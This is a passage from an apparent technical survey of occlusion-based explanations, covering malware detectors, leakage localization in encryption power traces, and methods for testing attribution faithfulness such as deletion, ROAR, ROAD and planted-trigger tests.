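One can reduce this ambiguity by first checking whether the network responds to the malicious record at all. To do this, one can copy the malicious process's row into a clean snapshot from the first half of the same run and change nothing else. If *d* rises enough to cause an alert, that row is sufficient evidence for this network, at least in a clean setting. Infected snapshots from runs that pass this check are much fairer test cases, because a method that ranks the malicious row near the bottom in them is suspect. The low rank could still be faithful if the malware's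 effects on other processes are also enough to cause an alert.

Klepetko kept each infection entirely within the training, validation or test data, which prevents near-copies of training snapshots from appearing in the test set. The test set has over 6,000 snapshots, but they come from only about 23 independent infections. If a method found the malicious process in 70% of those infections, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. A comparison of occlusion and replacement on this dataset could therefore detect a large difference between them but not a small one.

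### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

Researchers have explained online malware detectors more often with SHAP, LIME or permutation importance than with occlusion. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the samples and measures how much the model's accuracy drops, which describes the model's behavior over a whole dataset. LIME and SHAP explain one verdict at a time, but averaging the absolute values of SHAP scores over many samples also gives an overall ranking of features.

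All three methods rank metrics if the features are metrics. These rankings can show that a detector relies on network traffic, but an analyst still has to find out which process the traffic belongs to. Ranking processes requires treating each whole row as a feature. LIME and SHAP then also need values to replace the rows they remove, and the resulting inputs represent machines with far fewer processes than those produced by process occlusion.

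Shuffling one program's entire row between snapshots comes close to process replacement, but some of the replacement rows come from infected machines, and the method measures the loss of accuracy over all snapshots instead of the drop in one machine's score. Shuffling metrics one at a time can again produce impossible records, such as a process with more resident than virtual memory.

An overall ranking can also hide what matters on a particular machine. If one program's row is decisive in only one in twenty infected snapshots, shuffling it lowers the detector's accuracy by a few points at most. The program would rank low overall, yet process occlusion could correctly put it first for one of those machines. Such a disagreement isn't evidence against either method.

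### Headers, packets and flows

Klepetko also trained networks on CIC-IDS-2017, a collection of recorded network traffic with staged attacks. Each sample is one session, an exchange between two machines. The grid holds the session's first ten packets, one per row. Each row has 160 bytes, taken after removing the packet's first 14, which serve only the local network. Zeros fill any space left by missing or short packets. Klepetko then cut the 160 columns into four sections of 40 and stacked them into a 40 by 40 square.

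An occlusion test should cover whole fields or packets rather than square patches of the image. In the standard byte order, the source address of an IPv4 packet occupies columns 13 to 16. If the stacked sections keep the packets in order, the first packet occupies rows 1, 11, 21 and 31 of the image. A square window placed across rows 10 and 11 would therefore cover the start of the tenth packet and the middle of the first. Reordering the columns, as Klepetko did in 146 ways, can move the four bytes of one address far apart, so the software has to look up each byte's new position.

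Occluding a header field means changing it in every packet of the session. Source and destination addresses swap places in replies, so the software must find a machine's address in the source field of some packets and the destination field of others, and replace it with the same new address each time. It should also recalculate the checksums, which are numbers in the packet headers that depend on the address. A large drop in the score would show that the classifier relies on which machines are communicating, one possible shortcut in traffic data.

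Blanking the last packets of a session produces an input much like an ordinary short session, but blanking the third packet leaves a gap that no real session has. Moving the later packets up closes the gap but changes their positions, which also affects the drop in the classifier's score. Replacing the third packet with one from the same stage of a benign session avoids both problems, although the new packet's contents may not fit the rest of the exchange.

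A flow is all the traffic of one connection. In Klepetko's grids, removing the flow would blank the whole sample and measure only how the network classifies an empty grid. Flow occlusion makes sense for detectors that take many connections as input at once, because removing all of one connection's packets can show whether the alert depends on that connection.

Published occlusion experiments on packet grids seem as scarce as those on process matrices. Klepetko examined the packet networks with MiCAM, which doesn't measure how the output changes when a field or packet is removed.

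## Occlusion maps checked against known leaks in encryption hardware

Occlusion maps are easier to check on encryption chips than on malware, because nobody knows in advance which bytes of a malware file identify its family. For encryption chips, several public datasets let researchers calculate, without a neural network, which moments of a power trace depend on secret data, and then see whether a map highlights those moments.

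### Where the right answer comes from

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, so a network can sometimes infer secret-dependent values from power measurements. Security evaluators test for such leaks on a device whose key they know. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) point out in *It's Not Just a Phase* that the network's success alone shows designers only whether the device passes or fails. Each point in a power trace corresponds to a moment in the computation, so designers can use an occlusion map of the trace to find the instructions or circuits that need repair.

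The usual independent check is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For each point *t*, it sorts the traces into groups by the internal value the chip was processing and compares the differences between groups with the noise within them:

$$\text{SNR}_t = \frac{\text{variance of the group averages at } t}{\text{average variance within the groups at } t}$$

Suppose the chip draws an average of 10 units of power when a certain bit is 0 and 14 when it is 1, and the readings vary around those averages with a variance of 16. If both values are equally common, the two averages have a variance of 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 4/16 = 0.25. At moments when the power draw doesn't depend on the bit, the two averages are about the same and the SNR is about zero.

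Most of the studies below use ASCAD, a collection of traces from a small processor running the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). One version has a fixed key and 700 points per trace. The other has random keys in its training traces and 1,400 points per trace.

Even the list of known leaks can be incomplete. Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* that the creators of ASCAD traced the leakage in the fixed-key version to two pairs of internal values, and that later researchers found others. An occlusion map that highlights a moment outside the known leaks may therefore be correct.

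### What masking does to single-point occlusion

ASCAD's processor uses masking, a countermeasure that splits a secret value into random shares. For a single bit, the chip draws a random mask bit and works with the secret XOR the mask, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. This masked bit is 0 half the time whether the secret is 0 or 1, so neither it nor the mask alone contains any information about the secret, but together they determine it. The chip handles these two shares at different moments, so no single moment reveals the secret.

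Masking prevents any statistic that compares the secret with one point at a time from detecting the leak. Evaluators can still calculate the SNR of each share, but only if they know the masks.

Single-point occlusion starts from the full trace, so it can find masked leaks. Suppose a network reads the masked bit perfectly at one point and the mask with 90% accuracy at another. It gives the correct secret a probability of 0.9 on nine traces out of ten and 0.1 on the rest, an average of 0.82. If the network treats an occluded reading as missing, hiding either point reduces the average to 0.5. Both points therefore score 0.32, as in the earlier toy model that needs both parts.

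If the mask leaks again at a third moment, also with 90% accuracy and independent noise, the average probability rises to 0.89. Hiding one of the two mask readings lowers it only to 0.82, so each reading now scores 0.07, while the masked bit scores 0.39. The mask's points almost disappear from the map even though the mask has become easier to read.

Gammell and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a secret *Y* and a point $X_t$, statistics that examine one point at a time look for $I(Y; X_t)$, which is zero for each share under ideal masking. Single-point occlusion responds to

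$$I(Y; X_t \mid \text{all other points})$$

This is close to zero when other points contain the same information, even if $X_t$ reveals a good deal by itself.

The choice of fill causes less trouble in traces than in files. In *LEAX*, Lei and Wressnegger (2025) follow the common practice of rescaling the traces to zero mean, so a zero is the average reading at that moment, which is an ordinary value. But an average reading isn't quite the same as a missing one. If a chip's power rises with the number of ones in a byte, the network may respond to the zero as it would to a share with about four ones.

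### From single points to windows and sets

Hettwer and colleagues (2020) applied single-point occlusion, gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to power traces. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network's layers. *OccPoIs*, by Yap, Bhasin and Picek, says that this version of occlusion sets each point to zero, measures the drop in the score for the value implied by the correct key, and averages the drops over many traces.

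Hettwer and colleagues trained CNNs of the same design on four AES datasets and averaged the maps of 1,000 traces from each. To test the maps, they replaced up to 250 of the top-ranked points with noise and recorded how far the known key fell in the network's ranking of possible keys. On an unprotected chip, ordinary correlation with the secret-dependent value chose better points than any of the three network methods. The network methods did better than correlation when the same traces were misaligned by random shifts of up to 50 points, and also on ASCAD.

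Occlusion and LRP identified the most important points better than saliency did on ASCAD, but saliency was much better than both on the unprotected chip. Occlusion wasn't tested on the fourth dataset because the software didn't support it for networks with more than one input.

Hettwer and colleagues thought the occlusion and LRP maps of ASCAD mostly showed the four regions they expected. Lei and Wressnegger examined ASCAD maps from the three methods Hettwer and colleagues had used and found no clear regions of relevance. Both groups judged the maps by eye, so their findings don't settle how well occlusion works.

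In *Hide and Seek*, Schamberger, Egger and Tebelmann (2023) proposed occlusion techniques for finding the points that CNNs use to defeat masking, and applied them to the ASCAD databases. One technique hides a window of neighbouring points, which helps when a leak extends over several readings. Another hides two windows at once, which can show whether the network needs both or can use either one. Testing every pair of points in a 700-point trace requires 244,650 runs over the whole set of traces, but dividing the trace into seven-point windows and testing every pair of windows requires only 4,950.

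Yap and colleagues looked for a small set of points that is enough for the network to identify the known key. Their method goes through the points in random order and sets each to zero in every trace, restoring the point if the network no longer ranks the correct key first. It repeats this on the remaining points until it can't set any more to zero.

The CNNs for two unprotected chips each needed only one point, out of 5,000 for one chip and 1,250 for the other. The CNNs for ASCAD needed five points out of 700 with the fixed key and six out of 1,400 with random keys. All five fixed-key points lay where the shares were known to leak. The searches took 21 hours for the fixed-key version and 228 hours for the random-key version.

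One of the six random-key points didn't correlate strongly with any internal value that Yap and colleagues tested. They conclude that the network extracts complicated information from it. That is possible, but the method keeps a point if hiding it moves the correct key from first place to second on average, so a small accidental effect could also explain why it kept this one. Repeating the search on fresh traces would help distinguish these explanations.

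Yap and colleagues call the result the smallest set the network needs, although the method guarantees only that no single point in the set can be removed. They acknowledge that other sets may exist and that points outside the chosen set may still leak.

They also compared how informative the points chosen by different methods were. They gave the same number of top-ranked points from each method to a standard statistical model and counted the traces it needed to identify the known key, with fewer traces meaning more informative points. They did this for the original networks and for networks whose training they stopped early to avoid overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data). The networks with early stopping needed 31 and 36 points.

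| Method | Fixed key, 5 points | Fixed key, 31 points | Random keys, 6 points | Random keys, 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point occlusion | Failed | 2,775 | Failed | 10,763 |
| Gradient saliency | Failed | Failed | Failed | 22,631 |
| LRP | Failed | 1,496 | 50,061 | Failed |
| OccPoIs | 313 | 1,197 | 42,991 | 10,807 |
| Correlation using pairs of points | 367 | 2,707 | 7,184 | 5,427 |

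Single-point occlusion failed with the original networks, meaning that 10,000 traces weren't enough for the fixed key, or 100,000 for random keys. With the early-stopped networks, however, it ranked fourth and third of eight methods. On the unprotected chips, it ranked last and fifth of seven.

Less overfitting may explain the improvement, but the number of points also rose about sixfold. A method that selects only five points can easily take them all from one share, and then no model can recover the secret. Testing each network with each number of points would separate the two explanations.

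### Occlusion scored against the known leaks

Gammell and colleagues provide the most direct numerical comparison. They calculated the average SNR of the known leaking values at every point in six datasets and measured how closely each method's ranking of the points agreed with this average. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. ALL (Adversarial Leakage Localization) is their own method.

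| Method | ASCAD, fixed key | ASCAD, random keys | DPAv4 | AES-HD | OTiAiT | OTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| LRP | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Single-point occlusion | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion with windows | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion with pairs of windows | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
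| OccPoIs | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| ALL | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Occlusion with pairs of windows ranked first on DPAv4 and second on the other five datasets. Single windows did almost as well with far fewer runs. Single-point occlusion, LRP, and multiplying the gradient by the input gave the same results to two decimal places. Zeroing one point among hundreds probably changes the input so little that the gradient predicts the resulting drop almost exactly.

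Occluding windows of readings may help because neighbouring readings repeat the same information. But windows also smooth the map, which could improve its agreement with a leak that extends over several points even if hiding neighbours together made no difference. Averaging the single-point scores over windows of the same width would be a simple control for smoothing.

The ranking behind the 0.47 correlation includes all the points where nothing leaks, and their order is mostly noise, so the figure doesn't mean that half the map is wrong. The scores for OccPoIs are also unfairly low, because the method selects a handful of points and isn't designed to rank the rest.

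These networks were multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutional filters, so the figures may not carry over to CNNs. Gammell and colleagues also average the absolute size of each change, whereas Hettwer and colleagues average signed changes, which can cancel out when a point raises the score on some traces and lowers it on others.

On ASCAD with random keys, three pairs of internal values can reveal the secret. ALL found the leaks from all three pairs, while occlusion with pairs of seven-point windows clearly found the leaks from only one. In a simulation with many redundant pairs of shares, ALL worked with up to 64 times as many pairs as the best earlier neural-network method could handle.

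### Leaks that a network doesn't use

A point leaks if its reading helps to determine the secret, alone or with other points. But a network can ignore a leak because it has already learned to use another one, and if it has overfitted, it can respond to a point that doesn't leak. A faithful map would omit the unused leak and highlight the point that doesn't leak, and both would look like mistakes when the map is checked against the SNR.

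In DPAv4, three groups of points leak the same value, but Lei and Wressnegger conclude that their CNN learned mainly from points near position 850. A faithful map of that network could therefore leave the other two groups almost blank. The map would be accurate for someone studying the network, but a chip designer who repaired only the highlighted group would leave the device exposed.

Lei and Wressnegger's method, LEAX, addresses a different problem, which is that earlier methods explained only one of the network's 256 outputs for each trace. Each output corresponds to a possible internal value, and earlier methods explained the one implied by the correct key, which varies between traces because it also depends on the message. Lei and Wressnegger argue that explaining only one output discards evidence, because the predictions for any single trace are so uncertain that all 256 outputs contribute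 to the final result.

LEAX instead makes an average map for each possible value, using a variant of LRP that subtracts the evidence for the other values. The maps fall into two opposing groups. LEAX takes a representative map from each group, trains new networks only on the points that map highlights, and keeps the map whose networks need fewer traces to identify the key.

For a multilayer perceptron on ASCAD, the chosen LRP map peaked near points 180 and 514, where the mask and the masked value leak. When Lei and Wressnegger used the same LRP variant to explain only the value implied by the correct key, the map highlighted points 200 to 300 and 600 to 700, which don't match the known leaks. Filtering by the correct key also failed on their CNN. These failures are good evidence against combining the filter with that LRP variant. Lei and Wressnegger judged occlusion only by eye, so it has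 no rank in their comparison.

The new networks may use leaks that the original network ignored, so their success shows only that the selected points leak. On DPAv4, new networks identified the key from the points in either of the two opposing maps.

Adversarial methods are meant to find every leak by forcing the network to use leaks it would otherwise not use. *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy, 2024) describes a second component that adds noise during training to the points the network relies on. The network then has to find other leaks, and the amount of noise at each point becomes the map. This worked well on synthetic traces but poorly on real ones, where the results depended heavily on the training settings and on when training stopped. The paper's comparison used a gradient method to represent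 network explanations, so it doesn't show how occlusion would rank.

ALL, the 2025 method, hides points at random instead. It learns a probability $\gamma_t$ of hiding each point and tries to leave as little information about the secret as possible:

$$\min_{\gamma}\; I(Y; X_A \mid A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{1-\gamma_t} = C$$

Here *A* records which points remain visible, $X_A$ contains their readings, and *C* is a fixed budget. Hiding a point half the time uses 1 unit of the budget, and hiding it nine times out of ten uses 9, so the method has to concentrate on the leakiest points. The network trains at the same time and learns to use other leaks as one becomes unreliable.

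ALL therefore describes the device more than it explains any existing network. Its better agreement with the known leaks isn't evidence that occlusion is unfaithful to the networks it explains. Another test by Gammell and colleagues comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They hid all but a method's top-ranked points from an ordinarily trained network and averaged the correct key's rank over every possible number of points kept. A lower average is better, and random guessing among 256 possibilities gives about 128.

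On ASCAD with random keys, occlusion with windows scored 95.7 and ALL scored 104 (lower is better), although ALL agreed much better with the known leaks. This would be expected if ALL highlights leaks that the tested network doesn't use. But on the fixed-key version, ALL did slightly better, scoring 107.3 against 108.2.

For a designer, an occlusion map is most useful as a guide to the first repair. After the designer fixes the highlighted leak, the evaluator can record new traces, train a new network and make another map. If the new network still recovers the secret, the device still leaks, and the new map may show where.

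## How faithfulness is tested

Malware detectors have no equivalent of the known leaks in encryption chips. Most tests of faithfulness therefore remove parts of the input, retrain or randomise the model, or plant a feature whose effect researchers already know, and then check whether the attribution map fits the result.

### Deletion, insertion and their relatives

A deletion test needs a model, an input and a map that ranks the input's *n* parts. It overwrites the parts one at a time, highest-ranked first, and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts from an input made only of the fill and restores the parts in the same order. Let $x_{-k}$ be the input without its top *k* parts and $x_{+k}$ the input with only those parts. The areas under the two curves, which Schinagl and colleagues write as averages, are

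$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{-k}) \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{+k})$$

A good ranking has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, credit to DeYoung and colleagues (2020), make the same comparisons at a chosen cut-off:

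$$\text{Comp}_k = f(x) - f(x_{-k}) \qquad \text{Suff}_k = f(x) - f(x_{+k})$$

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the top *k* parts lowers the score a lot. Sufficiency tests the effect of keeping only those parts, and a value near zero means that they are enough to maintain the score. The average of $\text{Comp}_k$ over every *k* is $f(x) - \text{Del}$, so a paper that reports both this average and $\text{Del}$ for the same fill has reported only one test.

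Suppose a detector scores a program with four regions. An empty file scores 0.05. The header adds 0.3. The code and the text strings are redundant, so including either or both adds 0.6. The resources add nothing. The intact file scores 0.95.

| Order | Score after removing 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, strings, header, resources | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.350 | 0.800 |
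| Code, header, strings, resources | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.875 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.738 |

Both rankings score better than a random one on the deletion and insertion tests. The first scores higher on deletion because both redundant regions are removed early, while the second scores higher on insertion because one of those regions is restored and the header comes next. The scores differ even though neither ranking is inaccurate about the detector.

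*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes a similar split in real maps, where deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply and insertion favours more spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. One can also delete the lowest-ranked parts first, and a good map then keeps the score high for as long as possible. This checks the low end of the ranking, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, and a map can do well at one end and badly at the other.

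The deletion and insertion tests may fill in missing pixels differently. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant colour, because a classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because an oval region restored to a plain background might look like a balloon.

Passing the test shows that, under this fill, the top-ranked parts change this model's score faster than parts chosen at random would. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the attribution scores, so they don't test the sizes of those scores. A map that gives the header 0.31 and the code 0.30 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.01. Deletion areas also can't be compared between models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, note that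 a change in a model's confidence is enough to alter them.

Hesse and colleagues also question the practice of computing the attribution map once, for the intact input, and using it to choose what to remove until almost nothing is left. When they recomputed the map after every removal step, signed scores from integrated gradients and from gradient times input improved and became the best of those they compared. With a fixed map, absolute values had done better than signed scores.

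Some newer tests use the sizes of the scores by keeping each word of a text with a probability equal to its score and measuring how far the model's output moves. Huang and Chan found that a map can look more sufficient under such a test simply because its higher scores keep more of the text. For example, the test keeps twice as many words for a map with an average score of 0.6 as for one with an average of 0.3. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each map's scores to a power chosen for that map, so that the expected share of words kept is the same for every map. In their tests on language models, no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency measure.

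### When random removal wins

Any removal test needs a random ranking as a control, and the random ranking sometimes outperforms the explanation methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested ten explanation methods by removing the 10% of features that each ranked highest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, removing a random 10% lowered the score more than removing the features chosen by most of the methods. He and colleagues call this random dominance.

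The researchers suspect that the altered images were out of distribution. A separate detector flagged 10% of the original test images as out of distribution, 64% of the images with the top features removed, and almost all of the images with only the top features left on a black background. If scattered holes confuse a network wherever they fall, the test mostly measures how much the pattern of holes disrupts the network.

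For a malware detector, the control should match the map's regions in shape as well as size. If an occlusion map made of blocks is compared with randomly scattered bytes, a difference in the detector's output could be due to which bytes were occluded or to whether they formed one large gap or many small ones.

### Is the test just occlusion again?

Deletion tests and occlusion both overwrite parts of the input and measure the change in the classifier's score. If both use the same regions, fill and score, a part's occlusion value equals the drop at the first step of a deletion curve that begins with that part, so no other attribution method can produce a larger first drop than occlusion.

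If the model adds up separate contributions from each region, occlusion produces the lowest possible deletion area. Its advantage over random removal shrinks when regions carry redundant evidence. In the invented detector, occlusion gives the header a score of 0.3 and the other three regions zero, so it removes the header first and the rest in random order. Its deletion area averages 0.45, which is closer to the 0.51 for random removal than to the best possible 0.35.

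The overlap is complete in single-deletion tests, which remove one part at a time from the intact input. Hesse and colleagues divide each photograph into 16 patches, blank each patch in turn and record the drop in the logit. They calculate the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total score in each patch. Before the test, they fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch blanked, so that the altered images resemble its training data. The best of the standard methods reached a correlation of only 0.26 on ResNet-50.

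Occlusion wasn't among the 23 methods tested. An occlusion map made on the same fine-tuned network, with the same patches and fill, would score a perfect 1 because the test would be comparing the map with itself. The invented detector's occlusion map would also score 1, even though it assigns no importance to the code and strings.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compares four attribution methods on networks that label every pixel of a photograph. One method masks the squares of a grid and measures the drop in the target region's average probability. It did best on a deletion test that measures the drop in the same quantity, while a broader map based on gradients did best on the insertion test. This pattern could arise because the deletion test is circular, scoring the masking method on the quantity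 it already measures, or because the masking method is more faithful.

Defenders of removal tests can reply that faithfulness means matching how the model responds when part of the input is removed. Hesse and colleagues argue that an explanation approximates the model's causal structure, and that interventions are a proper way to estimate that structure. If an engineer wants to know how the score changes when a section becomes zeros, overwriting the section with zeros measures that change directly. Occlusion then wins removal tests because it measures the same effect that they do.

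That seems right, but it means the deletion test is no longer independent evidence for occlusion, because at the first step it only checks occlusion's arithmetic. The reply also doesn't explain why zeros are the right intervention, or whether the same regions would matter if benign code replaced them. Nor does it consider combinations of regions. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single-deletion tests treat patches as if the model processed each one independently, which real models may not do. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly warns that the result of a removal depends strongly on how many features are removed together.

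A fairer test would use a different fill and differently shaped regions from those used to make the map. For a byte classifier, one could make the map by filling square windows with zeros, then test it by replacing continuous stretches with benign bytes. If occlusion still beat gradient methods, the result would be much more informative, because the test would no longer repeat the measurement used to make the map. Occlusion might still have some advantage, since both procedures remove content.

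The problem also arises outside occlusion. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good areas under the deletion and insertion curves. High scores on new images show that the training worked, but other tests would have to show whether the maps are faithful in any wider sense.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the shock of an unfamiliar input. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

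1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall is better.
5. Repeat with other percentages and several training runs.

ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a third basic method all did worse than random removal on ROAR. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

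Occlusion wasn't in that comparison. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative network to produce realistic content from another class as the fill. It reports that occlusion with this fill did best overall in its own ROAR test. That is encouraging for realistic replacement, though the test covered explanations of why an image belongs to one class rather than another.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. GANMEX treats ROAR as indicating which features matter in the dataset more than which features a particular model uses. Hesse and colleagues add that each explanation method gets its own retrained model, which makes comparisons between methods less fair.

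Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration shows how far the two questions can diverge. They generated examples with 16 features from the formula

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Hooker and colleagues used a synthetic dataset in which only four of the 16 features contain information about the label. They tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. Removing those features without retraining quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR, the method that retrains the model after removing features, showed that the ranking was bad.

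However, every feature also contains a share of the same noise, *η*. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four, so it generally gives the 12 nonzero weights. The original model therefore depended on them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected that dependence. ROAR correctly showed a different fact, that a new model could do without them.

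The same thing could happen in the earlier packer example, where the faithful map highlights the restoring routine. Once that routine is removed from the training files, a new detector may learn to recognise the malware from its header. Accuracy would then stay high, and the faithful map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last redundant feature is removed.

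### Clues in the shape of the gap

Retraining can also let the new model learn from the position of the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map leads the test to blank out the object, but the new model can then infer the side from the position of the blank area. The good map fails the test because accuracy stays high.

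A network trained on only the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for full images. The ranking of eight explanation methods also depended on the order of removal. Removing the most important pixels first gave a ranking unrelated to the one from removing the least important first, with a correlation of −0.01.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), therefore replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. This raised the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so ROAD skips retraining and takes about 1% of the time. The fill suits photographs much better than byte images, where an average of neighbouring pixels is meaningless.

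The 2026 revision of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that ROAD has its own weakness. Blurring an attribution map before testing it can't add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, showed no clear benefit.

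The likely reason is that removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid areas. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal used information about the model.

Song and colleagues didn't test occlusion, but occlusion maps consist of blocks or overlapping windows, so they may well get the same unfair advantage over grainy maps. Blurring all the maps equally before comparing them would reduce this advantage.

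### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs less computation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Hooker and colleagues describe it as randomising the model's parameters or its training labels and measuring how much the map changes. If a trained network's map looks like a randomised network's map, it can't reflect what the trained network learned. An edge detector fails this check because it produces the same outlines whatever the weights are. According to Sakib and colleagues, the paper found that many saliency methods gave maps that were largely independent of the learned weights.

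Occlusion tends to pass tests that replace the model's weights because it calculates every score from differences between the model's outputs. New weights change the outputs and the differences between them.

Part of an occlusion map can stay the same after the model's weights are randomised. In the linear model, a cell's score is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and randomisation changes only $w_i$. Cells equal to the fill therefore score zero in both maps. If the comparison ignores signs, cells far from the fill also tend to score highly in both. The two maps of a byte image with wide black bands could therefore look alike even though the models' weights are unrelated. Leaving out the cells that equal the fill, or repeating the check with a second fill, would show how much of the resemblance comes from the file itself.

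The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method explains the model correctly. For example, a program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass because it would produce a completely different map for every model, even though its maps would explain nothing.

### Planting a feature

A planted-feature test checks an attribution map against a known answer, which ordinary data lack. Experimenters add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training inputs and give those inputs a chosen label. If the trained model then assigns that label to almost any input with the trigger, the trigger is evidently a large part of the reason. Experimenters usually score the map by trigger coverage, the share of the trigger that lies among the map's top-ranked parts.

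In their experiments on small photographs, He and colleagues added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to the lower right corner of 5% of the training images. The network gave the planted label to 99.6% of the CIFAR-10 images with this trigger.

High coverage shows that a method can find one strong, compact feature. It is weaker evidence of how the method would handle signals spread over a whole file, or two redundant regions. Occlusion is also very well suited to this test when its window is about the size of the trigger.

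A faithful map can have low coverage. The model may recognise the square from two of its corners, and the map should then leave the rest dark. Experimenters can check for this by removing pieces of the trigger and seeing which ones the model's output depends on, although this check is itself a form of occlusion.

Occlusion also can't remove a trigger that has the same value as the fill. For an Android malware detector, He and colleagues planted a trigger of 20 instructions that do nothing, which the dataset encodes as 0, so filling with zeros would leave it unchanged. They found occlusion too slow to run on this detector, so the problem didn't arise, but testing occlusion there would require a different fill or a different trigger.

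### Following a trend

The trend tests of He and colleagues are designed to avoid damaging the input. They gradually change the model or the input and check whether the attribution map changes along with it.

| Test | What changes | What should move together |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving model with backdoor | The model, saved at intervals while it learns the trigger | The probability of the planted label and the trigger coverage |
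| Partial trigger | The input, which contains from 10% to 100% of the trigger | The probability of the planted label and the trigger coverage |
| Evolving model | The model, saved at intervals during ordinary training | The change in the training loss and the share of top-ranked parts that are new |

The result is the Pearson correlation between the two series. If *P* is the series of probabilities and *S* the series of coverages, it is

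$$\rho(P, S) = \frac{\text{cov}(P, S)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_S}$$

where cov is the covariance and each *σ* a standard deviation. In one example of the first test, gradient saliency reached 0.98 and LIME 0.61. On CIFAR-10, the average over the three tests was 0.71 for occlusion and 0.62 for integrated gradients, both among the best of the ten methods.

For occlusion, this test gives better evidence than a deletion test, which repeats occlusion's own measurement. It is still far from conclusive, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. A map whose coverage of the trigger rises linearly with the probability, from 2% to 4%, scores a perfect 1 while missing nearly all of the trigger.

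A map can also do well on the partial-trigger test without using the model. For example, one that marked the brightest pixels could cover more of a white square as the square grew. It would fail the first test, where the image stays the same and only the model changes.

The evolving-model test needs no trigger, but it assumes that a map should stabilize when the loss does. A network can shift its reliance from one redundant feature to another while its loss stays flat, and a faithful map would then have to change. A network can also become more confident in the same features, which lowers its loss but should leave its map unchanged.

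### Agreement, stability and sparsity

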